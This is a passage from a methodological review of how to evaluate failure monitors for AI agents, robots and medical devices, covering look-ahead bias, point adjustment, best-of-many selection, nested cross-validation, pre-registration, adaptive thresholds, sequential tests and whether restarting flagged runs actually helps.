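The monitor received about as many turns at the fixed-turn checkpoint as at the 25% checkpoint, but nearly half of its apparent advantage over chance disappeared once the checkpoint no longer depended on the final length.

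The published results for the original monitor fit this explanation. Cho and colleagues set their checkpoints at 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the completed run, and report an AUROC of 0.656 at 25% on SWE-agent runs. To check whether their monitor was only measuring length, they tested length alone on complete runs. It scored 0.659 and their structural features scored 0.790, so the result for finished runs appears to be more than a length effect. But the monitor's score at 25% was no better than the score for final length alone.

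Another of their tests also depends, less obviously, on knowing when the run ends. A version that used only the last ten transitions between actions in a finished run reached 0.825, and they suggest running it live on a sliding window. But a live monitor would mostly read transitions from the middle of a run, where its accuracy could be much lower.

The alarm rules used by Cho and colleagues read actions one at a time and use limits set on training runs, so they could work during a run. They report that the monitor fired on average 32% of the way through. Using a percentage is fair here because it only describes the alarm's timing after the run has ended. The rules caught 95.5% of failures with a precision of 85.9%. However, 84.3% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 score (0.914 against 0.904).

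Look-ahead undermines a negative result less than a positive one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested whether an agent's uncertainty predicts failure on research questions that require long web searches. They used five open models and three benchmarks, and asked the agent to state its confidence at every step. They divided each run into tenths of its final length and left out runs with fewer than 11 steps, so both choices depended on information from the future. Even so, no measure of uncertainty had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the run. The agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85, but only at the last step.

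Knowing the final length would normally help a predictor, so the failure here is still informative. Li and colleagues raised the halfway AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62 by using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one, but this small gain is less certain. The lowest of 30 readings tends to be lower than the lowest of 10, so the lowest confidence so far may partly measure how long the run will be.

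Other recent studies avoid the problem. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) scores activation probes after a fixed number of rounds of interaction, using only the runs still active at that point. In one setting, a simulated online shop, the AUROC rose from 0.591 after one round to 0.896 after three. *AgentForesight* (2026) reads steps in order and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a threshold. Percentages also avoid the problem if they refer to a total known in advance, such as the planned budget of a training run.

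Tasks still differ in difficulty when runs are compared at a fixed checkpoint, so an AUROC of 0.896 after three rounds may come partly from recognising hard tasks. Later checkpoints also exclude short runs that have already ended. Following only the runs that reach the last checkpoint is a fair way to study how AUROC changes across checkpoints, but the figure for live use should include every run active at the checkpoint being scored.

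### Point adjustment and random scores

Researchers who detect anomalies in sensor and server data spent several years using a scoring rule that gave random guessing excellent scores. Under this rule, called point adjustment and introduced in 2018, evaluators count every reading in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any one of them.

In an example with ten readings, numbers 3 to 8 are anomalous, and a detector flags numbers 5 and 10. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

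| Scoring rule | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 17% | 0.25 |
| Point adjustment | 6 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 100% | 0.92 |
| Each event once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

The rule reflects a sensible idea, that an engineer who gets one alarm during an outage doesn't need another for every minute it lasts. But point adjustment counts one correct flag as six and each false flag as one, so it inflates precision as well as detection. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) gives a similar example in which the same predictions score 0.17 without the adjustment and 0.95 with it.

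Point adjustment can greatly inflate F1 when failures are long. Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, including four failures of 250 readings each, and a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. It will flag about 10 readings during failures and 90 at other times, for an F1 of about 0.02. But it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of flagging at least one reading in any given failure, and point adjustment then counts all 250 as detected. On average, about 919 of the 1,000 failure readings would count as detected, and F1 would be about 0.91.

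*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021, revised 2022) showed that random scores could match the best published methods on the field's standard data sets under point adjustment. Much of the reported progress might therefore have come from the scoring rule.

An evaluation of AI agents can repeat the mistake by treating a failed run as one long anomaly and accepting an alarm anywhere in it. Random alarms then catch long failed runs more often than short ones. Counting each event once, as in the last row of the table, corrects the precision but not this problem. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes that rule and a stricter one, *k*-delay adjustment, which in effect fixes a short window in advance by requiring an alarm within *k* readings of the start of the anomaly.

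Researchers have proposed many other replacements and disagree about what a good measure should reward. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, listed nine requirements, such as preferring earlier alarms and penalising repeated ones. None of the 37 measures they checked met all nine, and they then proposed two that do. However, which requirements are appropriate depends partly on how the monitor is used. For example, a repeated alarm adds work if someone has to investigate each one, but not if the first alarm has already stopped the run.

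### Reporting the best of several attempts

Most of the evidence that the replacement measures work came from the people who had proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them independently by trying to get high scores with detectors that have no skill. The main data were 250 recordings from a public archive, each with a single anomaly that typically covered 0.34% of the readings. For each recording, Lyu generated 41 sets of scores without using the anomaly's location, including random noise, random walks and regularly spaced spikes. Lyu also ran six real detectors and counted a measure as inflated on a recording if the best of *N* skill-free attempts reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score.

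The table covers three kinds of replacement. Affiliation F1 rewards alarms for being close to an anomaly. PA%K is a form of point adjustment that gives the detector credit for all of an anomalous stretch only if it flags at least K% of it. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR average the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve over several tolerances for timing errors.

| Measure | Inflated recordings, one attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
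|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The scoring rules proposed to replace point-adjusted F1 mostly work when an evaluator makes only one attempt. When the evaluator reports the best of many attempts, affiliation F1 and the ROC measures become unreliable. With 41 attempts, point-adjusted F1 was inflated on about 76% of recordings, and affiliation F1, which was meant to improve on it, was inflated on even more. VUS-ROC was inflated on 131 recordings where VUS-PR was not, and the reverse never happened, although the two measures come in the same software package and researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

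Lyu explains this by how much each measure varies by chance. A random detector's AUROC averages 0.5, but with only one anomaly per recording it varies widely, so the best of many attempts can come close to 1. A random detector's AUPRC stays near the prevalence, here less than 1%, so even a lucky attempt scores low. Affiliation F1 gives such generous credit for near misses that even a single random attempt scores a median of 0.68.

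The pattern held on most of Lyu's other data sets, with two exceptions. On one (SMD), the real detectors scored so well that the best of 41 random attempts rarely came close. On another (NAB), where a typical recording is 10% anomalous, VUS-PR was inflated on 25% of recordings and PA%K on 25% to 29%. Precision-recall measures are therefore less prone to inflation, but they can still be inflated. They probably give much less protection in a benchmark where half the agent runs fail, because a random detector's AUPRC is then near 0.5 and has plenty of room to vary.

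Picking the best signal after seeing the results inflates AUROC, especially in a small study of an AI monitor. With 10 failed and 10 healthy runs, the best of 20 unrelated random signals has an average AUROC of about 0.75. With 100 of each, the average is 0.58. If the evaluator may also reverse a signal that scores below 0.5, the smaller study's average rises to about 0.79. The 20 signals could be different features, or 20 training runs of the same probe with different random seeds.

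Choosing settings after seeing the results does not weaken a comparison if the choice favours the competitor. Cho and colleagues used the best of 20 configurations of a rival monitor, ProbGuard, on each data set and reversed its scores where that helped. ProbGuard's mean AUROC was still only 0.641, against 0.817 for their own monitor. The result would have been hard to interpret if they had selected their own monitor's configuration this way and tested only one configuration of ProbGuard.

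*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) takes a different approach to generous scoring rules. It compares the gain from a wider timing tolerance with what a random detector would score, using a correction long established in the study of clustering:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score)

The same correction works for prediction windows. If the service monitor catches 90% of failures with a 30-hour window, where random alarms would catch 45%, the adjusted score is 0.82. If it catches 90% with a 100-hour window, where random alarms would catch 86%, the score is only 0.26. The formula corrects for the width of the window but not for repeated attempts, so an evaluator who reports the best of 20 attempts has to subtract the expected best of 20 random attempts instead of the average for one.

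### Tuning and testing on the same failures

Anomaly-detection studies commonly report the F1 score at whichever threshold gives the best result on the test data. Sørbø and Ruocco describe the case for evaluating detectors independently of how their developers set the threshold, because choosing a threshold is a separate problem and treating it the same way for every detector makes the comparison fairer. They also give the opposing argument that anyone who uses a detector has to set a threshold, so it makes sense to test the detector and threshold together. The second argument is stronger for a failure monitor, because an operator has to choose the threshold before the next failure.

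Choosing the threshold after seeing the results can produce a large error. Suppose a monitor's scores are random, so the true difference between its detection rate and false-alarm rate is zero at every threshold. If the evaluator picks the threshold with the largest observed difference, that difference will average 23 percentage points with 10 failed and 10 healthy runs, and 8 points with 100 of each.

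Ordinary cross-validation does not fully solve this. The evaluator splits the data into, say, five parts, trains the monitor on four, tests it on the fifth, and rotates until every part has served as the test. Each test uses runs that the monitor has not seen. But if the evaluator does this for 50 combinations of signals and thresholds and reports the best result, the same test runs are used both to choose the combination and to measure its performance.

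Nested cross-validation keeps the choice separate from the test:

1. Divide the tasks into five groups, with all runs of a task in the same group.
2. Set one group aside. Choose the signals, settings and threshold using only the other four, by cross-validating within them.
3. Train the chosen monitor on all four groups, and test it once on the group set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside, and combine the five results.

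Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues chose the settings of their activation probes this way. To simulate stopping runs early, they used a simpler split, tuning the thresholds on 250 tasks and testing them on another 250. The stricter test of CURA described earlier followed the same principle.

The signal chosen may differ across the five rounds, so the result estimates how well the whole selection procedure works, not the accuracy of one particular monitor. The five monitors' scores may also be on different scales, so calculating the AUROC within each test group and averaging the results is safer than ranking all the runs together. With only 10 failures, each test group contains about two, so the results of individual rounds are very noisy.

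Nested cross-validation also can't correct for choices made outside it. If a researcher reads all the failed transcripts, notices that agents often repeat a command before failing, and adds a count of repeated commands to the monitor, every test group has already influenced the design. Choosing a window after looking at a plot of all the alarms creates the same problem.

### Labelling exploratory results

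Looking for patterns after the outcomes are known is a normal part of developing a monitor. It can show a team that most useful alarms come 12 hours before the failure, or that the monitor misses one type of failure altogether. But it is a mistake to report such a finding as if the team had predicted it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) label the difference well in *CatchBench*, a benchmark of methods for catching agents' failures before, during and after a run. For early warnings, they tested whether each AUROC differed from 0.70, in two sets of 20 comparisons. They fixed the τ-bench set before scoring anything. They put together the set for SWE-Gym, a collection of coding runs, after seeing its scores, and they call those results exploratory. They also state that the 95% confidence intervals for their 138 comparisons are not corrected for multiple comparisons. About seven of the intervals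 should therefore miss the true value by chance.

The same study shows why it helps to report the alternatives. The researchers tested whether features describing how an agent's steps depend on one another improve failure detection beyond what the size of the run predicts. On SWE-Gym, adding these features raised the AUROC by 0.147 when the model allowed only a straight-line effect of size, but lowered it by 0.005 when the adjustment for size was more flexible. On τ-bench, the gain was about 0.046 either way. Reporting only the first figure would have made the features look very valuable for coding runs, though most of that gain probably came from inadequate adjustment for size.

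An evaluator reporting an exploratory result should say which choices they made after the outcomes were known, how many alternatives they tried and what each of them gave, so that readers can judge the search. The evaluator should also list any failures they left out and explain why. If the search followed fixed rules, they should repeat it on shuffled data and report the resulting *p*-value with the best result. For example, "The best of 12 windows, chosen after scoring, caught 9 of 10 failures (corrected *p* = 0.08)" is a useful report of a promising window. Shortening it to "The monitor caught 90% of failures" would leave out the number of failures and the search that produced the result.

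## Testing an unchanged monitor on new runs

A monitor found by searching through many windows and signals may still work on new runs. Finding out requires a prospective test, in which the evaluator fixes the monitor, threshold, window, definition of failure and rule for ending the test before any of the test runs exist.

Testing on held-out runs, which the monitor was not trained on, gives weaker evidence than testing on new runs. Because the held-out runs already exist, a team can adjust the monitor after a poor result and test it on them again. These runs tend to come from the same weeks, tasks and software versions as the training runs. Stored logs can also contain entries that would have arrived too late for a live monitor to use.

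### Writing the plan down

Suppose the team with the invented service monitor wants to confirm its result. Its plan might contain these entries.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Software version, model weights and list of inputs |
| Threshold | A risk score of 0.7 |
| Timing | A gap of 2 hours and a window of 30 hours |
| Failure | Any outage longer than five minutes, dated from the first failed request |
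| Data included | All traffic from 1 January, including outages that a supplier caused |
| End of the test | 100 failures or 18 months, whichever comes first |
| Claim | A detection rate above 80%, with at most 0.02 false alarms per hour |

The rule for ending the test matters because a team that can stop whenever it likes can stop just after a lucky series of detections.

Pre-registration means recording such a plan, with a date, where others can later check it. Jadhav and colleagues saved each plan in a private code repository with a time stamp before opening the result it governed, and logged every opening. The one exception was the plan for one of their four robot models, which entered the repository about two hours after they had opened that model's first result. They state that the record can't prove whether they wrote the plan before opening the result. The time stamps are evidence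 that the researchers had not tuned the plans to the results, but the real-robot runs were not new because they came from an existing public collection.

Cao and colleagues registered 120 predictions, of which 69 held. They also registered two definitions of failure for AppWorld, but both produced too few failures. They chose a third after seeing those results, disclosed that they had done so, and registered the new definition for a replication with 16 new programs. The programs' own checks missed 95% of failures in the replication, compared with 89% the first time, so the late choice of definition does not explain the original finding.

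### Recording alarms without acting on them

A prospective test can begin with silent deployment, as in the hospital test of the rebuilt Epic sepsis model. The monitor reads live data and writes each alarm to a log, with the time the score became available. Nobody who could influence a run or label its outcome sees the log, so the runs end as they would have without the monitor.

Live operation also reveals faults that don't appear in a cleaned data set. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes an early trial of a brain implant in six dogs, in which interruptions to the radio signal spoiled 3.8% of 11,671 hours of recording. If a failure occurs during such an interruption, the evaluator should count it as missed, because an operator would have had no warning.

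The drawback is that every failure the monitor could have helped prevent still happens. That may be acceptable for a coding agent whose patches are reviewed by a person, but it is hard to justify when a failure could do serious damage. In that case, the team can keep its existing safeguards active and run only the new monitor silently.

### Seizure prediction, from early claims to a live trial

Seizure researchers were slow to learn the value of prospective tests. In 2002, *Prediction of epileptic seizures*, a review in *The Lancet Neurology*, described growing evidence that seizures develop minutes to hours before the first symptoms, and predicted that implanted warning devices would follow. A study published in 2005 reported predicting 92.3% of seizures about 91 minutes ahead, with one false warning every 8.27 hours, or about three a day. It used data from two patients, and according to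 DiLorenzo and colleagues, nobody else has reproduced the result.

By then, seizure-prediction researchers had begun testing their methods on continuous recordings lasting several days. Mormann, Andrzejak and colleagues (2006), in *Seizure prediction*, found that most studies from the 1990s and around 2000 had reported promising results, but that more recent evaluations could not reproduce them. Their review reached no definite conclusion on whether seizures could be predicted at all.

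In *Seizure prediction*, a later review with the same main title, Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues explain much of the discrepancy. Studies with short or selected recordings generally reported higher detection rates and fewer false alarms than studies with more data. Winterhalder and colleagues had criticised the use of such recordings in 2003. The reviewers also blame testing on the training data.

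| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 study | 2 patients | 92.3% of seizures predicted |
| Contests in 2007 and 2009 | Continuous recordings from 3 patients | None of the entrants (fewer than 10) did better than chance |
| 2014 contest | Ten-minute segments, from recordings with 942 human and 348 canine seizures | Best AUROC 0.84 |
| 2016 contest | Recordings from 3 patients with 1,139 seizures | Best AUROC 0.81 |
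| Live trial of an implant | 9 patients, four months each | 54% to 100% of seizures predicted, depending on the patient |

The two later contests attracted more than 1,200 participants, so some entries could have scored well by luck. The 2014 winner's AUROC fell by only 8% on a much larger data set, which suggests luck was not the main reason for its score. Even so, Kuhlmann and colleagues argue that shared databases can only generate hypotheses. The recordings already exist, and researchers keep trying new methods on them.

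The live trial began in Melbourne in 2010. Cook, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*, report its results, and the device's maker, NeuroVista, funded the work. The company had already examined more than 5,000 candidate signal measures on recordings from hospital patients, and tested its algorithms on separate recordings from 49 others. The trial then added two further stages:

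1. Surgeons implanted the device in 15 patients. It recorded their brain activity without showing any warnings, and 14 patients completed this stage. NeuroVista used the recordings to train a separate algorithm for each patient.
2. Each algorithm had to detect more than 65% of that patient's recorded seizures and do better than chance. Eleven passed. NeuroVista then loaded each of those patients' algorithms onto the handheld unit that had recorded their data, and the unit began to show a red light for high risk, white for moderate and blue for low.

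Kuhlmann and colleagues give live results for nine patients, all better than chance. For one patient, the red light was on 27% of the time and came on before 86% of seizures. For two others, it was on 31% and 3% of the time and came on before 100% of seizures. Both 100% results are based on three seizures, so the exact 95% interval for each runs from 29% to 100%. A light that was on at random 31% of the time would have about a 3% chance of being on before all three seizures.

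For the other six patients, the device caught 54% to 71% of seizures, with the red light on for 15% to 41% of the time. Every algorithm had passed the 65% requirement on recorded data, so at least one did worse live than in its earlier test. The trial's results leave out the three patients whose algorithms never passed, so they show how well the device works for people in whom it has already shown promise, not for everyone who has the operation.

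The implant counted seizures reliably, which the patients' diaries would not have done. DiLorenzo and colleagues compared the two and found that the diary count ranged from 6% of the device's count to more than 13 times that count. They also report that many patients' algorithms needed retraining about every four months.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar runs

A threshold that gives the intended false-alarm rate on one set of runs can give a very different rate on the next. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The study set each threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of successful validation runs, then counted false alarms on other runs.

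| Monitor | False alarms on new successful runs |
|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 26.5% |
| Time since the arm last moved appreciably | 7.25% and 7.04% (two robot models) |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | 2.3% |

The probe still ranked failures well, so the main problem was its threshold. If 14% of runs fail, as in the study's main test of one robot model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 26.5% reduces the precision of a monitor that catches every failure from 76% to 38%.

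The probe was tested on tasks outside its training data, which is harder than the simpler monitors' test on new runs of familiar tasks. The exact value of the 26.5% figure is also uncertain, because it averages three repeats with only three unfamiliar tasks in each. But a deployed monitor will have to handle unfamiliar tasks too, and a threshold set on familiar tasks gives little assurance that it will work on them.

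The monitored system can also change, for instance when its developers update the model, so a threshold that was right at first may not stay right.

### Updating the threshold after deployment

Jadhav and colleagues' monitor, *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, adjusts its threshold as outcomes arrive. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the rule is:

- After a successful run with an alarm, raise the threshold by 0.045.
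- After a successful run without an alarm, lower it by 0.005.
- After a failed run, leave it alone.

One false alarm raises the threshold as much as nine successful runs without an alarm lower it, so the threshold settles where about one successful run in ten has an alarm. Failed runs must be left out of the updates because an alarm on a failed run is correct. Updating after every run raised the threshold until the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when only successful runs counted.

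The rule is mathematically guaranteed to keep the overall false-alarm rate within 21/*N* of the target after *N* successful runs, whatever the scores are. This margin is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 successful runs but 21 points after 100, so the guarantee is weak early on.

In simulation, the updated threshold gave a false-alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9% in all six sets of tasks, even though the lighting, objects, camera position or robot hardware kept changing. A different monitor with a fixed threshold had rates of 8.2% to 23.2%. The updated threshold did worse when the lighting and objects changed together, with false alarms on 19% to 37% of successes. Failures were common under that combination, and where 77% of runs failed, a block of 60 runs contained only about 14 successes, so the threshold could move only about 14 times. The guarantee covers the average over the whole deployment,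 so the false-alarm rate can still be high for part of it.

Moving a threshold cannot help if the monitor no longer gives failing runs higher scores than successful ones, so the monitor also refits the last layer of its network after each run. On recordings of real robots that had switched to a new task or a new version of their control model, the refitted monitor had a within-task AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for a monitor whose network stayed fixed. The two monitors did equally well for the first ten runs after a switch, and the refitted monitor's lead then grew as outcomes came in. Before any switch, the refitted monitor did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.62.

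Updating also depends on outcomes being reported promptly and accurately. On the real-robot recordings, withholding half of the outcomes lowered the AUROC by 0.060, and reversing a fifth of them lowered it by 0.036.

An evaluator can still test a changing monitor on new runs by keeping its update rule fixed. The evaluator must log each score before the monitor receives that run's outcome, as in these experiments. The result then applies to the monitor and its update rule together.

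### Checking the results as they arrive

A prospective test can take months, and the team will want to look at the results before it ends. With an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 19%. With a sequential test, the team can look after every run and still keep that chance at or below 5%.

Suppose an operator accepts false alarms on at most 10% of healthy runs, and wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to something like 25%. The evaluator starts with a running score of 1 and multiplies it after each healthy run:

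- by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 if there was a false alarm
- by 0.75/0.90 = 0.833 if there was none

If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.833 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If the rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every run and conclude that the rate is above 10% as soon as the score reaches 20.

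For example, if the first 18 healthy runs include five false alarms, the score is 2.5⁵ × 0.833¹³ = 9.1. A sixth false alarm on the next run raises it to 22.8, and the evaluator can stop. In an ordinary test planned for exactly 19 runs, five false alarms would have been enough, so being able to check the results at any time makes this test somewhat less sensitive.

The test assumes that the evaluator chose the 25% in advance and labelled the healthy runs correctly. It also assumes that, if the monitor is within its limit, the chance of a false alarm on the next run is at most 10% whatever happened before. Ten consecutive attempts at one awkward task would break this condition, because one false alarm makes another likely. With 25% as the chosen value, the test will usually miss an actual false-alarm rate between 10% and about 17%, because the score tends to shrink over time at those rates.

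### When few runs have reliable labels

Labelling every run by hand is often too expensive. A language-model judge can label all of them, but its errors would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by using a small random sample of human labels to correct the judge:

estimated error rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled runs + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled runs)

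Suppose that, according to the judge, the monitor was wrong on 12% of 950 runs. People label another 50 runs, chosen at random, and find that the monitor was wrong on 16% of them. The judge's figure for the same 50 runs is 10%. The estimated error rate is then 12% + (16% − 10%) = 18%. This estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor, but a better judge makes it more precise.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build a sequential test on this estimate. The test tracks a deployed model's average error rate since launch and calculates a lower confidence bound that holds at every time step at once. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before launch plus a margin the operator has chosen to tolerate. The method needs independent samples, at least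 one true label at each step, and an error measure with fixed limits, such as right or wrong. It requires no assumptions about how conditions change or how good the judge is.

In one experiment, a language model answered 16 questions per step, and one of the 16 had a true label. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, and a test using only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 530. With the strongest judge, GPT-4.1, the combined method raised its alarm at about step 450.

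The judge's labels helped modestly, but both methods were slow to raise an alarm. Much of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch, because later bad steps take a long time to outweigh 200 good ones. The researchers' default settings also allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

### Acting on alarms changes the outcomes

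Once staff respond to alarms, the records no longer show whether a flagged run would have failed without a response. In a hypothetical service, 100 of 1,000 runs would fail if nobody intervened. The monitor flags 100 runs, including 80 of those that would fail.

| What staff do, and which runs the evaluator counts | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts, all runs counted | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
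| Staff act on every alarm and rescue 60 runs, all runs counted | 20/100 = 20% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Staff act on the 60 alarms that look worst, only untouched runs counted | 24/40 = 60% | 24/44 = 55% |

In the second row, the monitor appears to have poor precision because staff acted on its alarms and prevented failures. The last row leaves out the 60 runs that staff acted on, since their outcomes may have changed, but this removes the clearest failures, as 56 of those runs would have failed without intervention.

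Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, describe the same bias in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If doctors arrange follow-up for high-risk patients, the model's measured precision will be too low, and the share of low-risk patients who stay well will appear too high. The bias can also cause tests for whether a model has got worse to raise false alarms or miss a real decline.

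Sometimes the untreated cases are still enough. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, recommend checking outcomes separately at each level of risk. For an AI service, the evaluator would ask what share of runs with a score of 0.7 fail when nobody intervenes, and whether that share is changing. They prove that untreated cases can answer this under either of two conditions:

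- Staff decide whether to act using only the risk score and other recorded information that the analysis takes into account. Untouched runs with a score of 0.7 are then a fair sample of all runs with that score.
- Staff also use information that nobody records, but the bias this causes at each score stays the same over time. The measured failure rate is then wrong by a constant amount, so a change in it is still real.

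Both conditions are hard to verify. If operators at first act on the score alone and later start reading transcripts before deciding, they will get better at picking out the failing runs. The runs they leave alone would then fail less often at every score, even though the monitor had not changed.

Randomisation avoids these assumptions. In the hypothetical service, the operator could choose 20 of the 100 alarms at random and leave those runs alone. If 16 of them failed, the estimated precision would be 80%, with an exact 95% interval of 56% to 94%. At that rate, about 80 of the 100 flagged runs would fail without intervention. The monitor missed another 20 failures, so its estimated detection rate would be 80 out of 100, or 80%. Staff might have prevented the 16 failures, so the method suits failures that are minor or reversible.

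Stopping runs also removes outcomes that an updating monitor would have learned from. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this by stopping a random half of the runs with alarms and hiding their outcomes from the part of the monitor that ranks runs. The within-task AUROC changed little, by between −0.004 and +0.006 when each remaining run counted once, and by between −0.019 and +0.002 when remaining runs with alarms counted double to make up for the missing ones. An operator who stops every run at its first alarm would have no outcomes from runs with alarms to learn from.

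## Whether an accurate alarm improves the outcome

A correct alarm is useful only if someone can respond in a way that improves the result. They might restart the run, stop it to save computing, correct the agent or hand the task to a stronger model. Any of these responses can fail to rescue a failing run or spoil one that would have succeeded. The value of a monitor therefore depends on how often each of these happens, which AUROC, detection rate and false-alarm rate don't measure.

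### The gain from restarting flagged runs

Suppose an operator restarts every run that the monitor flags, and the new attempt gets whatever budget is left. Four quantities determine how much the success rate changes:

- *s*, the chance that a run would succeed if left alone
- *r*, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining budget
- *d*, the detection rate
- *f*, the false-alarm rate per run

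Failing runs that the monitor catches make up a share (1 − *s*)*d* of all runs, and restarting rescues a fraction *r* of them. Successful runs that it wrongly flags make up a share *sf*, and restarting loses a fraction 1 − *r* of those. So

gain = (1 − *s*)*dr* − *sf*(1 − *r*)

Jain and Vedam, who derive this formula, apply it to a monitor that classifies 90% of runs correctly. Of 100 runs, 50 would fail and 50 would succeed. The monitor flags 45 of the runs that would fail and 5 of the runs that would succeed.

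| Chance that a restart succeeds | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Change in success rate | Change from restarting all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 points | −50 points |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | −40 points |
| 50% | 22.5 | 2.5 | +20 points | 0 |
| 80% | 36 | 1 | +35 points | +30 points |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. Restarting flagged runs improves the outcome only when *r* exceeds the share of those runs that would have succeeded anyway, which is one minus the precision (here 5 of 50, or 10%).

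The last column shows what the operator could achieve without a monitor. When restarts succeed 80% of the time, restarting every run gains 30 points. The monitor adds only five more, and a perfect monitor would add ten. If the monitor were compared only with leaving every run alone, it would appear to add 35 points.

The formula also assumes that a restart is as likely to succeed after an alarm as at any other time. That is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task, but not for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, imagine an agent that attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, solving 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A monitor that flags every hard task catches 90% of the failures and raises false alarms on 10% of the successes. With an average restart success rate of 50%, the formula predicts a gain of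 20 percentage points. But the gain is zero, because every restart goes to a hard task. In 100 runs, the monitor flags 50, of which 5 would have succeeded without a restart, and only 5 of the 50 restarts succeed.

Real coding agents partly resemble this example. In Shi and Assunção's data on seven recent models, 45% of the failures were on issues that none of the seven solved. In a separate collection of repeated runs by two older models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same model on the same issue, so restarting could turn many failures into successes. However, the predictors they tested added no measurable information beyond the issue's difficulty and the model's identity, so alarms based on them could not identify which failures a restart would fix.

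### A restart rule on 19 software tasks

Jain and Vedam also collected 194 runs on 19 tasks from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. They tested a fixed rule instead of a trained monitor. If the agent has not solved the task by call 16 of its 30 model calls, the operator restarts it with the remaining 14. They estimated the effect by replaying recorded attempts, five for each task and model.

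| Model and tasks | Success without restarts | Success with restarts | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first 7 tasks | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 (0.00 to 6.86) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same 7 tasks | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 (−69.14 to −17.71) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 new tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 harder new tasks | 4% | 0% | −4.00 (−16.00 to 0.00) |

They had chosen call 16 because it gave the best result for Luna on the first seven tasks. The whole gain came from one task, on which four of Luna's five attempts succeeded within nine calls and the fifth failed. Replacing the failed attempt with a fresh one, which had an estimated 80% chance of success, adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 2.29 percentage points. DeepSeek worked more slowly. At least 16 of its 24 successes came after call 16, so the rule would have cut those runs off.

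They then asked whether restarting or continuing was better in 130 of the runs, for each task and model at six decision points. Their audit recommends an action only if the exact confidence intervals for the two success rates do not overlap. It certified none of the 103 comparisons mentioned earlier because the intervals overlapped in all of them.

With five attempts per task, the audit could only abstain, because its correction for multiple comparisons makes each interval very wide. Five successes in five attempts give a lower limit of 15%, and no successes in five give an upper limit of 85%, so the intervals overlap even for the most extreme results. With equal numbers of attempts for each action, the audit would need at least 14 per action to certify a difference, even if one action always succeeded and the other always failed. The abstentions therefore don't show that the two actions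 are equally good, or that continuing is safer. They also don't contradict the large loss for DeepSeek, which is an average over seven tasks and takes less evidence to establish than a difference on each task.

Another experiment shows why evaluators should measure the final outcome. Some agents kept making invalid tool calls until the software ended the run. Giving them a fresh conversation while keeping their edited files reduced such endings from 90% of runs to none. But the agents given a fresh conversation succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 for those without it, and cost 57% more to run.

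### Whether the alarm comes in time

A rescue may be possible early in a run and impossible later. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this in their RESCUE study of simulated robot arms:

1. Run the robot normally and save the complete state of the simulation and the controller every 8 or 10 steps.
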